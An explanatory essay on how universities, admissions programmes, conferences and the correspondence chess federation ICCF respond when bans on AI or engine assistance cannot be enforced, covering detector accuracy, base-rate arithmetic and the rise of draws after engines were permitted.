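# How institutions change their rules when bans on AI assistance cannot be enforced

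## Why bans on machine help fail, and what can replace them

Many institutions ask people to do a piece of work alone and then judge them by the result. Universities mark essays, chess federations rank players by their games, and journals decide which papers to print. A ban on machine help forbids people from giving some or all of that work to a computer program. People gave up little by obeying such bans while the programs were bad at the work. That changed early in correspondence chess, where opponents send each other moves over days or weeks and nobody watches them think. Chess engines, the programs that evaluate positions and recommend moves, came to play better than the people consulting them. The change came to writing in November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that runs on a language model and can produce a passable essay in seconds.

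A ban on AI help can fail badly even when every applicant signs a statement that they followed it. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, examined 7,462 applications to an American master's programme in public policy from 2020 to 2025. Every applicant signed a statement that they had followed the rules on outside help, and from 2023 it ruled out generative AI by name. A commercial detector found practically no AI-written essays in the three admissions cycles before ChatGPT, but in 2025 it found at least one in 56% of applications. The share of applicants who broke the rules was probably higher, because the researchers counted only essays that AI had mainly written, and the programme forbade lighter help too.

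A ban is enforceable if the institution catches violations often enough, and accuses honest people rarely enough, that most people comply. This requires a clear rule about what is banned, a way to detect violations, evidence strong enough to justify punishment, and a penalty that deters.

### What an enforceable ban needs

People can only follow a rule about AI help if they can tell which uses it allows. *Where's the line?* (Corbin, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 19 students and 12 staff at a large Australian university. Students had often worked out their own fairly intricate rules about which uses of AI were acceptable, and teachers felt unsure what to tell them. The boundary is hard to draw because correcting a sentence shades into rephrasing it, and rephrasing shades into drafting. Even machine learning researchers, who ought to know the tools, draw it in different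 places. *Policy-Conditioned AI-Use Detection* (Diaz-Rodriguez and Jia, 2026) compares two conferences in the field and notes that NeurIPS does not require authors to mention routine language editing by AI, while ICLR does.

Individuals suffer when the line between permitted and banned help is unclear. The OIA's *AI and academic misconduct* (2025), a case summary from the student ombudsman for England and Wales, describes an international student whose coursework was flagged by the AI check in Turnitin, a program universities use to screen student work. The university questioned the student in person, was not satisfied, and gave a mark of zero. The student had used the writing assistant Grammarly, thinking the rules allowed it for someone whose first language was not English. The ombudsman found the student's complaint justified.

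To enforce a ban, an institution also needs evidence of a breach. Unlike a student who hires a ghostwriter, one who uses a chatbot has no accomplice or payment to hide. The help is nearly free and private, and the finished text carries no label. Diaz-Rodriguez and Jia grade the evidence an institution might hold, from the text alone, to the text with a structured disclosure, to the text with records from approved tools, to a writing process that somebody has largely observed. Most bans on AI writing rely on the lowest grade, the text alone.

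Many universities sort assignments into red, amber and green according to how much AI a student may use. In *Talk is cheap*, Corbin, Dawson and Liu (2025) call the result an "enforcement illusion". They compare these schemes to traffic lights on a road with no cameras or patrols, as Times Higher Education's *Universities' AI safeguards promote 'enforcement illusion'* (2025) reports. Cameras do seem to improve driving on actual roads, both at the junctions where they are installed and nearby, according to INFORMS's *AI Traffic Enforcement Minimizes Crashes Without Shifting Risk, Study Finds* (2025), a summary of research in *Management Science*.

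Asking experienced readers to spot AI writing is a poor substitute for watching people write. Isley and colleagues asked admissions officers to rate how likely it was that AI had written each of a set of essays, half of which a detector had classed as probably human and half as probably AI. Given one essay of each kind, the officers would rate the probable AI essay as more suspicious about 70% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. When they leaned towards calling an essay AI-written, the detector agreed about two thirds of the time.

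Readers still act on their hunches about AI use. After adjusting for several hundred facts about each applicant, Isley and colleagues estimated that each AI-written essay lowered the chance of admission by about 1.5 percentage points, in a programme that had no procedure for finding or punishing AI use. The figure is rough, because applicants who used AI may differ from those who did not in ways the data missed, but it is consistent with Times Higher Education's *Academics 'marking students down' when they suspect AI use*. This is about the worst kind of penalty, because it can hardly deter anyone when it is unannounced, and nobody can appeal against it.

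Open punishment requires proof. *Complaints relating to AI and academic misconduct*, from the student ombudsman, the OIA, describes universities deciding AI misconduct cases on the balance of probability, meaning misconduct must be more likely than not. It tells them to give clear reasons for the finding and to explain why a lesser penalty would not be enough. A score from detection software does not supply those reasons. In July 2025 the OIA criticised universities that had relied too heavily on such software, as Times Higher Education's *Students win plagiarism appeals over generative AI detection tool* (2025) reports.

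The penalty, finally, has to make cheating a bad bet. Suppose that cheating brings a gain *g*, that punishment costs *L*, that a cheat gets punished with probability *t*, and that an honest person gets punished by mistake with probability *f*. Then honesty is the better bet only if

(*t* − *f*) × *L* > *g*.

If an institution catches one cheat in fifty and never accuses an honest person, the penalty must be more than fifty times as large as the benefit of cheating to deter it. The institution can raise the penalty (*L*), up to expulsion, but a committee will want better proof before it expels anybody, which lowers the chance of catching a cheat (*t*). A higher rate of false accusations (*f*) also weakens deterrence, because people who expect to be accused either way have less reason not to cheat.

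### The arithmetic of detection

An AI-text detector is software that estimates from the wording alone whether a language model wrote a text. Its two error rates are the share of AI text it misses and the false positive rate, which is the share of honest work it wrongly flags. A misconduct panel needs to know how likely a particular flagged student is to have cheated, which it cannot work out from these rates alone. It also needs the base rate, which is the share of all work in which people used the forbidden help.

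If students used AI on 200 of 1,000 essays, a detector that catches 90% of AI essays flags 180 of them. With a false positive rate of 1%, it also flags 8 of the 800 essays written without AI, so about 4% of the 188 flags are wrong. That share changes if the rate of AI use, the detection rate or the false positive rate changes.

| Share of essays that used AI | False positive rate | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are wrong |
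|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1% | 180 | 8 | about 4% |
| 20% | 5% | 180 | 40 | about 18% |
| 2% | 1% | 18 | about 10 | about 35% |
| 2% | 5% | 18 | 49 | about 73% |

The detector in the third row is exactly the same as the one in the first. All that changed is how many people cheated, and the share of wrong accusations went from one in twenty-five to more than one in three. In general, for a base rate *b*, a catch rate *t* and a false positive rate *f*, the probability that a flagged essay really used AI is

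*bt* / (*bt* + (1 − *b*)*f*).

Diaz-Rodriguez and Jia do the same calculation for a conference with 20,000 submissions and a detector that catches 80% of violations with a 1% false positive rate. If 5% of authors broke the rule, about four in five flags are correct. If only 1% did, the detector catches 160 violators and flags 198 people who complied.

The base rate in practice depends on what the rule forbids. Times Higher Education's *Universities need to 'redefine cheating' in age of AI* (2025) reports a survey in which 22% of students in the UK admitted to using AI to cheat in the past year, close to the first row of the table. CQUniversity's *Catch them or trust them?* cites Turnitin figures for Australia from October 2025 to April 2026, in which 53.6% of submissions contained some AI-generated text and 10% were more than 80% AI-generated. A university that bans every trace of AI would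 therefore face a base rate of around half, and one that bans only wholesale substitution perhaps a tenth. At rates like these, a good detector's flags are mostly right. In a course where the ban is working and cheating is rare, as in the third row, the same flag deserves much less trust.

Even a flag that is right 96% of the time is weak proof against one student. The 96% is a rate across many flagged essays, and a panel judging one student does not know the base rate of AI use for that course and assignment. It also does not know how often the detector wrongly flags that student's writing, because the published false positive rate is an average over many writers. The chance of a false flag also grows with each essay. A student who submits 30 honest essays over a degree, each with an independent 1% risk, has about a 26% chance of being falsely flagged at least once.

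The risks may well not be independent from one essay to the next. In another of the ombudsman's cases, from the OIA's *AI and academic misconduct*, a student given a mark of zero replied that the software had also flagged an earlier essay, which the university had accepted as the student's own work. If a detector misreads a student's natural style, a second flag adds little evidence to the first, though it will look like a pattern to a panel.

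Diaz-Rodriguez and Jia observe that when a detector flags a text with a score of 0.87, the accused has no claim to rebut. They propose that the institution decide in advance what rate of false accusations it will tolerate, and that it state what hypothesis it tested and what kind of text it used to calibrate the test. It would start by requesting clarification and move in steps up to a sanction, with a higher standard of proof at each step. A detector's report alone would never be enough for a sanction.

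### How good the detectors have become

Early AI detectors deserved their bad reputation. OpenAI withdrew its own in 2023 because of low accuracy. In 2025, Future Campus's *TEQSA signals end to tolerance of AI assessment inertia* quoted Australia's higher education regulator, TEQSA, as saying that detecting AI use with certainty was "all but impossible". But by then the best detectors were already very good at identifying text taken straight from a model.

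AI detectors vary too much in accuracy to generalise about them. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, collected 1,992 human passages from before 2020 in six genres, from novels and news to résumés and restaurant reviews. They had four language models write a matching passage for each, then tested three commercial detectors and one open-source program on all the passages. At an ordinary threshold (a score of 0.5 out of 1), the commercial detector Pangram flagged none of the human passages and missed between 1% and 3% of the AI ones, depending on the model. GPTZero flagged 0.7% of the human passages. Originality.ai flagged only 0.1%, but it missed up to 37% of one model's output. The open-source program flagged 95% of the human passages.

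Jabarian and Imas also propose that an institution first choose a "policy cap", the highest false positive rate it will accept, and then set the detector's threshold so that the rate stays below the cap. Under a cap of 0.5%, Pangram was the only detector that still caught nearly all the AI text.

Later tests found similar results. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) reports no errors by Pangram or GPTZero on 200 human and 200 AI texts, although 200 human texts are too few to rule out a false positive rate of 1%. The research group Epoch AI tested the June 2026 versions of Pangram, GPTZero and Originality.ai on 495 passages by 99 established writers. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none as AI-written, and Originality.ai flagged 19, 16 of them fiction. All three caught at least 99% of AI text written from a plain request but missed 10% to 18% in a harder condition.

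*Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) is the largest and most recent test. It used about 36,000 documents and found that Pangram and Google's general-purpose model Gemini 4 Carbon each caught 97% of fully AI-generated text. Pangram flagged none of the 9,687 English documents trusted to be human-written, and Gemini flagged one. One of the researchers works for Pangram's maker, but Jabarian and Imas, who declare no conflict of interest, had reached much the same verdict on Pangram a year earlier. The 2026 sample is entirely in English, so it provides no evidence that the near-zero rate of false flags holds for other languages.

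With a false positive rate of 0.01%, the table above would show only one wrong flag for every 10,000 honest essays. At that rate, the base-rate objection would have almost no force if every text were written either by a person unaided or entirely by a model.

Much real writing is neither purely human nor purely AI-generated. Desai and colleagues had a separate category for texts in which a person supplied the ideas and a model wrote, rewrote or polished the prose. The best models classified these texts correctly only 77% to 81% of the time, partly because there is no agreed standard for the correct label. The researchers counted any text that had passed through a model as AI prose, even in a dataset where the lightest edits changed a median of 2% of the words. Pangram calls a text AI-assisted only above a certain amount of editing. Because the definitions differ, the researchers did not score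 Pangram on these texts.

Two detectors can disagree about the same page. For *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025), Russell, Karpinska and colleagues ran GPTZero on 1,000 newspaper articles, half of which Pangram had labelled AI and half human. They counted "mixed" as AI and found that the two detectors disagreed on 118 articles. In 108 of those cases, Pangram's label was AI and GPTZero's was human.

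Detectors often flag text that AI has lightly edited. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) reports a test on research abstracts lightly edited by a model. Pangram flagged 64% of the edited abstracts from 2013–15 and 80% of those from 2023–25, while GPTZero flagged 38% and 49%. Neither flagged any of the 2013–15 originals. Human editing can also shift detectors' scores. *Style as a Confound* (2026) compares 135,389 academic texts before and after professional editing, and finds that the same edits raised some detectors' scores and lowered others'.

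Whether it is a mistake to flag a lightly edited text depends on the rule. Under a ban on all AI help, the flag is correct, but many institutions let students use AI to fix grammar and forbid them to use it for writing. Suppose a university with this rule receives 1,000 essays: 200 drafted by AI, 300 written by students who had AI tidy the English, and 500 written without AI. If a detector catches 97% of the drafted essays, flags 64% of the tidied ones and never flags unaided work, it will flag 194 students who broke the rule and 192 who kept it. About half of the accusations would be unjust, even though AI had worked on every flagged essay. This is only an illustration, because the two rates come from different kinds of text.

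Diaz-Rodriguez and Jia use peer review, in which researchers assess each other's unpublished papers, to show that detecting AI text does not establish whether someone broke a rule. A reviewer who writes a full assessment and asks a model to correct the English has kept most conferences' rules. A reviewer who pastes the confidential manuscript into a public chatbot has broken them, even if every word of the review is the reviewer's own. Yet a detector is more likely to flag the first reviewer. Greater accuracy would not help, because the rules govern what reviewers do and a detector only measures where text came from.

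### Unenforceable, or merely costly

Some bans on AI help could be enforced, but the institution is unwilling to commit the resources. A university can keep AI out of an essay by having students write it in a hall, under observation, on computers the university controls, but this takes rooms and staff time. A ban is unenforceable when any method that worked would ruin the activity. A chess federation that posted an arbiter beside every correspondence player, day and night for weeks, would no longer be running correspondence chess.

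The master's programme had rules on both sides of this distinction. It received about 1,240 applications in an average year, each with five essays of at most 500 words. At the price Desai and colleagues give for Pangram, five cents per hundred words, screening all of them would cost around $1,600. Fair hearings would be a greater burden than the software. If 56% of applicants had at least one flagged essay, the programme would have to hear some 700 cases each year before it could make any offers. The ban on essays that AI had mostly written was therefore enforceable, but only if the programme could take on those hearings. The same attestation also forbade lighter help, which no detector can prove well enough to justify punishment.

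The line between bans that are unenforceable and bans that are merely costly to enforce can move. Since 2023, better detectors have moved bans on wholly AI-written English prose from the first group towards the second. This could reverse, since Jabarian and Imas expect a continuing arms race and recommend regular audits. Institutions can also look for evidence beyond wording. Chess organisations compare a player's moves with an engine's, and one machine learning conference put hidden marks in submitted papers. Another option is to make some AI use visible. NeurIPS lets its reviewers use only a language model that the conference has approved, and only on certain papers. Diaz-Rodriguez and Jia note that this turns a private act into a logged one. The conference still cannot see whether reviewers use other tools.

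### What institutions do instead

The simplest response is to permit AI help. The institution then has no ban to enforce, but the contest or grade now measures what a person can do with AI.

An organiser who wants to preserve the unassisted activity can set up separate divisions, one that allows machine help and one that forbids it. People who like working with the tools can then use them legitimately, but someone still has to enforce the ban in the other division.

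Institutions can keep the ban and have students work under supervision. Corbin and colleagues call supervised essays a structural change, meaning one that alters the task itself, rather than an instruction students can ignore.

Institutions can change what they score so that people may still use AI but gain less from it. A teacher can grade the writing process, or the student's spoken answers to unpredictable questions about the finished work. Where AI help has made everyone's results look alike, an organiser can look for another way to tell them apart.

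A disclosure rule permits AI help if people say they used it. It requires honesty about a smaller matter than a ban does, but Diaz-Rodriguez and Jia point out that people will declare less if they suspect that a declaration will invite scrutiny.

Organisers can enforce limits on volume without knowing who used machine help. If that help lets one person send in twenty applications instead of two, a cap on applications per person deals with the increase, and the organiser only has to count.

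The last option is to keep the ban and rely on people's word. Corbin and colleagues think the time spent drafting such rules would be better spent redesigning assessments. Carrigan (2026), replying to them in a blog post, agrees that clearer rules do not solve the problem but still thinks they are worth having. Carrigan argues that shared expectations are valuable in themselves and let an institution target its misconduct procedures more precisely. This is plausible where people know one another or have little to gain. But applicants to a competitive master's programme are strangers with a great deal to gain, and the signed statement did not make them comply. The programme overhauled its admissions process after Isley and colleagues showed it their results.

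## Correspondence chess: how the world federation came to permit engines

The International Correspondence Chess Federation (ICCF), which runs the world championship, allows chess engines in every rated game. Judging by its own documents, the ICCF probably never had a written ban on engines, and it spelled out its permission only after players had begun to take it for granted. This differs from the usual account, in which organisers banned engines, found that they could not enforce the ban, and gave up.

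### A game built on research

The ICCF's laws of the game define correspondence chess as any game in which the players do not sit opposite each other at a board (ICCF, 2018). For most of its history, players sent their moves by post. In international events they sent a move every three or four weeks and might spend a year or more winning a delicate endgame, according to Hartston's newspaper column *Chess* (1996). E-mail sped up play, as did the web server the ICCF opened in 2004. According to the minutes of that year's ICCF congress, where national delegates vote on the rules, games that had once taken years now took months or even weeks (ICCF, 2004).

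Correspondence players may open a book, consult notes and move the pieces around to test an idea, all of which are forbidden during a game at a tournament board. A player could have three weeks to reply, so organisers could not have prevented the use of books, and the research was a large part of the attraction.

It could also reveal things that grandmasters had missed. Hartston describes a sharp opening line from a 1966 game between Igor Zaitsev and Anatoly Karpov. Zaitsev called one of Black's options "very risky", and two later grandmaster games avoided it. In the Danish correspondence championship of 1994, a player named Christensen played it, and White resigned four moves later.

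Correspondence players always had help. They could use books and notes but were not supposed to let another person choose their moves. Engines fitted neither category well. An engine is an object, like a book, but it can also assess the exact position in front of the player, as a strong friend could. While engines analysed positions poorly, people had little reason to decide which of the two they resembled.

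### From a doubtful aid to a necessity

In 1963 the former world champion Vasily Smyslov argued on Moscow television that a machine could not outplay a human at chess, just as a mechanical composer could not rival human imagination. In April 2004, after checking some old games with a program and finding one mistake after another, he said, "Yes, the computer can outdo anyone now." *Chess and Computers*, the chess historian Winter's collection of articles and readers' letters, presents the two remarks together.

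Most of the change came in the last fifteen of those years. By 1989 the research computer Deep Thought had beaten the Danish grandmaster Bent Larsen, and one of Winter's correspondents put it 30th in the American rankings. But correspondence players at home had only programs on floppy disks, which played a fair game at best.

A 1989 publication of a letter from Ludwig Steinkohl in West Germany to Winter is good evidence of how players saw engines at the time. Steinkohl reported that people no longer said computers would kill correspondence chess, and that players accepted them as they accepted opening books. He doubted whether computers were any use, since some people said that leaving one to analyse all night achieved nothing.

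Chess programs for home computers were still uneven in the mid-1990s. Winter tried a 25-franc CD-ROM from 1996 on a famous game of 1883, and almost at once it found a forced checkmate in seven moves that the winner had overlooked. But it could not verify a ten-move checkmate announced in 1858. The American player Jon Edwards, who won a strong correspondence tournament in 1996, recalls in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (2023) that the engines on sale then were too weak to make a real difference. He wrote this after winning the 32nd world championship.

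In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the reigning world champion, Garry Kasparov. Ordinary computers caught up over the following decade, but a good player with an engine could still beat an engine alone. Edwards gives an example from a game that reached a position in a recent opening book, which considered only castling. The engines of the day also recommended castling, because it left White a pawn ahead. Edwards saw that the extra pawn was worthless, since Black could set up a blockade that White would never break, and found a rook move that led to a different, winning endgame. The win was too many moves ahead for the engines to calculate.

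Edwards thinks such chances have become much rarer since neural-network engines arrived. When he ran cherished old correspondence games through the new programs, he found serious errors in almost all of them. The Croatian player Leonardo Ljubicic, who won the 28th world championship in 2016, had already said that nobody could achieve a significant result without engines and databases.

### Whether there was ever a ban

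Writing about Ljubicic's victory in the Washington Times (2016), the chess columnist David Sands mourned the old game and said the organisers of the world championship had "thrown in the towel". In his account, they let everybody use engines because engines had become too strong and policing the players was practically impossible. This implies an earlier ban, but the column does not cite one or date the decision to allow engines.

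The ICCF's own records give the story little support. ICCF's *1990 presidium* (1990), the record of a meeting of the federation's leaders, mentions computers alongside fax machines as a new way to send moves.

The ICCF came closest to a ban twelve years later, when its president put draft conduct guidelines to the 2002 congress. Under the draft, printed with the minutes (ICCF 2002), players were expected to decide their moves "without seeking external advice". The stated reason was that there was no satisfaction in playing moves they had not worked out with their own skills. The draft did not mention engines, though an engine's recommendation surely counts as external advice on a natural reading.

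Delegates proposed various amendments, ran out of time, and postponed adoption until the next congress so that members could discuss the more controversial proposals. The printed draft ends with a note that the 2002 congress had adopted it, but the account of the discussion is more reliable, because the final version gives 2003 as the year of adoption.

That final version, which the ICCF (2004) published with the documents for its Champions League, does not mention external advice. Players must still decide their own moves, but the unacceptable behaviour is now to "have someone else play your games". The stated reason is that the system of ratings and titles is based on the assumption that the person named on the entry list is the one playing. The ICCF (2004) kept this wording in the code that its congress approved the following year.

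Delegates therefore had a phrase in front of them that could have outlawed engines, and a year later they adopted a code without it. They may not have had engines in mind, since the phrase, taken literally, would also have outlawed opening books.

The ICCF's leaders said little in these years about any trouble they had keeping engines out of play. Opening the 2004 congress, the president, Josef Mrkvička, listed the big changes of the previous five years as e-mail, play on web servers, and competition from dozens of online clubs where people could play for free. Engines do not appear in the minutes' account of his speech.

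Two years later, in 2006, Mrkvička's successor as ICCF president, Med Samraoui, openly defended the use of engines in an address to FIDE, the world federation for face-to-face chess. Samraoui admitted that some face-to-face players thought poorly of correspondence chess now that programs were so strong, but said most strong correspondence players still believed that programs would never kill it. These players also held that using "modern tools" to analyse a game in progress would always be ethical, just as moving the pieces was. To show that people still mattered, Samraoui cited a correspondence grandmaster who had beaten Hydra, one of the strongest chess machines of the time.

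Samraoui answers the old question of what an engine resembles by grouping it with books and analysis boards, which players may use, rather than with a friend who plays the game for them. Steinkohl had described players making the same comparison in 1989, when engines were too weak for it to matter much.

The ICCF most likely tolerated engines while they were weak, never adopted a written ban, and wrote down its permission later. This is not proven, because the conduct codes begin only in 2002, and the old Rules of Play, which the ICCF replaced at the start of 2003, could have contained an earlier ban. But if they did, it is odd that the 2002 draft contains an instruction to players to think for themselves but no mention of the ban.

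Sands was right that a ban would have been practically impossible to police, but the claim that this motivated the ICCF is a guess. Neither Samraoui's speech nor the conduct codes contain the argument. Samraoui instead defended engines as legitimate tools, though an official whose federation could not enforce a ban would have had good reason to say that in public rather than admit that nobody could stop people from using them.

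### The rule today

The rules that the ICCF (2026) brought into force on 1 January 2026 now explicitly permit the use of computers. In section 1.3.1, which covers the organisation of all its tournaments, delegates to the 2025 congress added "(including allowing the use of computers)" after the words "Any ICCF rated event must use all ICCF rules" (proposal 2025-058).

The parenthesis is aimed more at organisers than at players, who had been using engines for years. The ICCF's members are national federations, which also run their own tournaments. A 2019 rule already required any event with players from more than one national federation to follow all ICCF rules, with a few listed exceptions, according to the summary of changes at the front of the 2020 rulebook (ICCF, 2020). The 2026 wording makes the rule on engines explicit. A national federation can hold a tournament without them, but the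 games cannot count towards ICCF ratings.

The rulebook permits computers, and some results now depend on them. A tablebase is a computer-generated database that gives the correct result of every position with only a few pieces left, currently up to seven. Tournament directors, the officials who run ICCF events, have a procedure for handling players' claims based on seven-piece tablebases.

### What players still may not do

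With engines permitted, the remaining prohibitions mostly concern people. The first forbids players from having someone else play their games. It is narrower than the 2002 draft, which also banned outside advice. Handing a whole game to a friend clearly breaks the rule. It is less clear whether a player may ask a friend about one difficult position, since the adopted code left out the ban on advice but players are still expected to decide for themselves.

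The ICCF is no more able to detect a player secretly consulting a grandmaster than a player using an engine at home. But permitting engines has made secret consultation much less tempting, because players can openly consult a program that plays better than any grandmaster.

Players also may not collude, for example by agreeing a result in advance. The 2026 rules have a section on how tournament directors should handle suspected collusion, and others on improper messages and on harassing an opponent with repeated draw offers. The ICCF's world tournament director, or a deputy, must now review every open or invitational international event that a national federation sponsors, including the player list and ratings, before it goes online. The director can order changes if something looks improper, and the organisers can appeal.

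The ICCF also restricts the publication of unfinished games. Under a rule from 2004, a player could put a game in progress on a website only if the opponent agreed, the published position was at least three moves behind, and all the player's games in the tournament already differed from one another. The last condition presumably stopped anyone from copying moves from a parallel game. Breaches were publicly visible, so the ICCF could enforce the rule with little effort, and tournament directors had to investigate only when somebody complained. A player was ordered to correct the page after a first breach, lost ten days of thinking time in every game after a second, and was disqualified after a third.

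The ICCF's newest prohibition, in force since January 2026, bars anyone from holding several accounts under clearly different names, "whether run manually and/or automatically". Violators have all their accounts suspended, including the one in their real name. Delegates passed the rule as proposal 2025-050, after an unusually long investigation by Dennis Doren, the ICCF's rules director.

The case began with an allegation that someone other than the named account holder was playing (Doren, 2025, *Report of the Rules Director*). Doren spent about two months investigating, using data from Austin Lockwood, the ICCF's services director. The allegation was correct, and the investigation uncovered five more fraudulent accounts. The ICCF closed all six.

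The complainant was right about the fraud, but Doren concluded that none of the evidence submitted had any statistical, logical or factual value, and established the fraud from other data. Doren will not reveal what the data were or how the analysis worked, because people who knew could avoid detection next time. That is understandable, but anyone Doren accuses in future will find it hard to rebut a method that the ICCF keeps secret.

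The rule on accounts is easier to enforce than a ban on engines would be, because the ICCF does not have to find out how anybody chose a move. It has to show that two accounts belong to one person, and it runs the server on which both accounts play. The rule also protects the ICCF's most important requirement, that a title belong to a real person who played the games, which still applies when everyone may use the same engines.

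### The case for permission

The strongest argument for letting everyone use engines is that honest players can then use them too, so all players compete on equal terms. If the ICCF banned engines but could not enforce the ban, honest players would face opponents with a large, hidden advantage. In the championship that Ljubicic won, each finalist played 16 games. If engines had been banned and one finalist in ten had used one anyway, an honest finalist would have had about an 81% chance of facing at least one of them.

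The terms are only roughly equal, because some players own better computers than others. Edwards writes that most players can afford a powerful desktop machine and a database of millions of games, but this leaves out some of the people the game has traditionally served. In 2006 Samraoui spoke proudly of offering chess to people who could not travel to tournaments, including prisoners, and a prisoner playing by post is unlikely to have a powerful computer.

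Permission also spares players from false accusations of using an engine. An investigator enforcing a ban would have to rely mainly on comparing a player's moves with an engine's recommendations. This would catch some engine users. Edwards's old games were full of errors a modern engine would not make, so a player who made none in a whole tournament would look suspicious.

But a more careful cheat could choose moves unaided and use the engine only to check for blunders. Honest players would also often send engine moves without having touched an engine, because they are allowed to use books and databases, which are now full of moves that somebody else has checked by computer. One popular service that Edwards mentions stores the results of its users' engine analysis for others to look up. To make a ban on engines coherent, the ICCF would have to forbid much of the research material that players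 have always relied on, or decide how much computer analysis a book may contain.

Enforcing a ban would also require people to hear the cases. In 2004 every ICCF official, including the president, was a volunteer. In 2002 its appeals commission reported more than 100 appeals since the previous congress and considered that too many, although the business it described included no engine cases. Doren's investigation of six accounts took months of one volunteer's spare time. If players could accuse each other of using engines, most accusations would probably rest on evidence no better than that complainant's, and an official would have to look into each one.

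The penalties would have to be severe as well. The conduct code of 2003 set a two-year ban for a serious first offence and five years for a repeat. Because an engine helps in every game and a committee could rarely prove its use, deterring cheating would require something harsher than two years. Volunteers would then be ending people's playing careers based on the quality of their moves.

### The complaint that the old game is gone

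Critics of permitting engines mostly argue that the game has lost something valuable, not that a ban would work. Sands missed the pleasure of months of concentration and painstaking analysis, and compared the modern game to contests in which engineering students' small robots smash each other up. The ICCF's own 2002 draft had made much the same point, denying that there was any satisfaction in playing moves one had not worked out oneself.

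Correspondence players still contribute to their games. Ljubicic described the winning skill as having the time, patience and composure to feed the computer more good ideas than the opponent does. Edwards called one important discovery of 2017 "human inspired and computer confirmed". This is a real skill, and people evidently enjoy it, but it differs from the one earlier champions had. Players can no longer use ICCF events to find out how well they think alone, given enough time. Engines have also made winning very hard, and draws are now so common that the ICCF has had to look for new ways to separate the players.

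The ICCF might in principle have met the complaint by offering one title with engines and another without. In the 1963 television discussion, the grandmaster David Bronstein guessed that by 2000 there would be separate championships for humans and machines. In the year to July 2025, the ICCF's Rules Committee considered a division of rated events without engines, but the idea did not win majority support. Doren's report gives no reason, though an obvious difficulty is that the ICCF would have to police the new division, which would bring back the problems that permission had removed. Later in 2025 the congress passed the clause requiring all rated events to allow computers. Players who want a game without engines now have to find it outside the ICCF's rated events, for instance in an American league that still forbids engines.

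## Correspondence chess after permission: draws and new ways to score

Players who stay in the ICCF's rated events can use any engine, but at the top they hardly ever win a game. Hans Berliner won the 5th world championship in the 1960s with twelve more wins than losses (+12), finishing three points ahead of everyone else. Jon Edwards won the 32nd in 2022 with +2, and admits in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* that one of his wins came from a clerical error.

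### Where the wins went

Most experts believe that chess is a draw if neither side makes a mistake, and modern engines make very few. Now that the rules permit engines, both players can use them, so the draws are partly a sign that players compete on roughly equal terms.

Wins became rare as engines improved, not as soon as players were allowed to use them. Players were using engines openly by 2006, but nobody had to share the world title until the 31st final, which ended in 2022.

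| Final | Played | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 5th | 1965–1968 | Berliner champion with +12 |
| 27th | 2011–2014 | Aleksandr Dronov champion with 3 wins and 13 draws |
| 28th | 2013–2016 | Leonardo Ljubicic champion; 87% of games drawn |
| 31st | 2019–2022 | Three joint champions |
| 32nd | 2020–2022 | Edwards champion with +2 |
| 33rd | 2022–2025 | Ten joint champions |

Even in the 27th final, at least five players drew all 16 of their games, according to the standings in *27th Correspondence World Championship Tournament*. A final with 17 players has 136 games, so a draw rate of 87% means about 18 decisive games. Arno Nickel, a correspondence grandmaster and chess publisher in Berlin, puts the rate in many tournaments today at around 98% in *Not all draws are the same* (2025), which would mean two or three decisive games in a final of that size.

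The few wins that remain often have little to do with chess. Uski (2023), in *ICCF World Championship 33 Final*, told a computer chess forum that all 55 games finished a year into the 33rd final were draws. Another member, Uri Blass, thought the whole event might produce a single win, from somebody miscopying an engine's move. A month later there were nine wins, because Dronov, by then a three-time champion, had died on 7 December 2023 and the opponents whose games against Dronov were still running received a full point. Those who had already drawn with Dronov kept their half point. Ten players shared the title, and most of them probably owed their share to receiving a full point instead of a half.

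A third member of the forum, Harvey Williamson, described much the same thing in the final of the European championship. One player let the clock run out in most of their games, which gave many opponents a win, but Williamson had already agreed to a draw with that player.

The 32nd final may have had a similar problem. A contributor to the US Chess forum noted in *USA's Jon Edwards is 32nd World Correspondence Chess Champion* that nobody except the last-placed player had won or lost more than two games. The contributor ran a couple of that player's losses through an engine and found the final positions even.

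Since January 2026, when a player dies, the ICCF has sent their unfinished games to adjudication, in which officials judge the position on the board. The player must have made at least one move and must not have already lost a game in the event on time. Adjudication is much fairer to everyone else, and it will produce more draws because the positions are nearly always level.

When players tie, the ICCF normally looks first at who won more games. If they are still tied, it compares their Sonneborn-Berger scores, which add the full score of each opponent a player beat and half the score of each opponent the player drew with. It then looks at the games between the tied players. None of these methods can break the tie when every game was drawn.

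In one semi-final of a tournament for the German federation's 75th anniversary, 11 of the 13 players tied for first place. The table in ICCF's *BdF-75 /SF 2, 75yearsBdF /SF 2* shows that they drew every game among themselves and that each had one win, against an opponent who ran out of time. Their Sonneborn-Berger tie-break scores were also identical.

So many draws also hide differences in strength. In the other semi-final, recorded in ICCF's *BdF-75 /SF 1, 75yearsBdF /SF 1*, the three players who tied for first had ratings of 2483, 2188 and 2021. Under the usual rating formula, the highest-rated of them should score about 93% of the points against the lowest-rated, but the two drew.

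The ICCF also publishes the table of a seven-player preliminary group in which six players, rated from 1938 to 2410, tied for first. None of them had beaten anyone except the seventh player, rated 1525. The final tie-break gave the place to the player with the lowest average rating at the start.

### What a person still adds

"Freestyle" tournaments in the mid-2000s gave good reason to think that people would matter for a long time. They took hours instead of months, and a team could be any mix of people and programs. Two American amateurs with three ordinary computers won the best-known one in 2005, ahead of teams that included grandmasters. Garry Kasparov later concluded that a good method of working with an engine counted for more than a strong player or a fast machine.

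The evidence from the same years was more mixed than this famous result suggests. In 2005 Nickel reported in *Das Fernschach lebt* ("Correspondence chess lives") on a match against six engines playing anonymously under the names of planets. The engines led 3.5 to 1.5 with one game unfinished. Freestyle continued for years afterwards, and a 2017 tour offered $20,000 in prizes. Nickel called freestyle the Formula 1 of chess in a 2011 article listed in the Chessprogramming wiki's *Arno Nickel*. The comparison fits because a racing driver needs both skill and a good car. But freestyle teams could show their skill only because the engines of the day still made mistakes that a careful person could catch.

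Edwards (2023) believes that some of this skill survives. In *Human Champion of Computer Chess*, Edwards attributes the result of the 32nd championship to long plans that a person thought of and a computer checked, rather than to the powerful machines the new champion owned. Edwards also says that engines are weakest when the pawns are locked and the players must plan far ahead.

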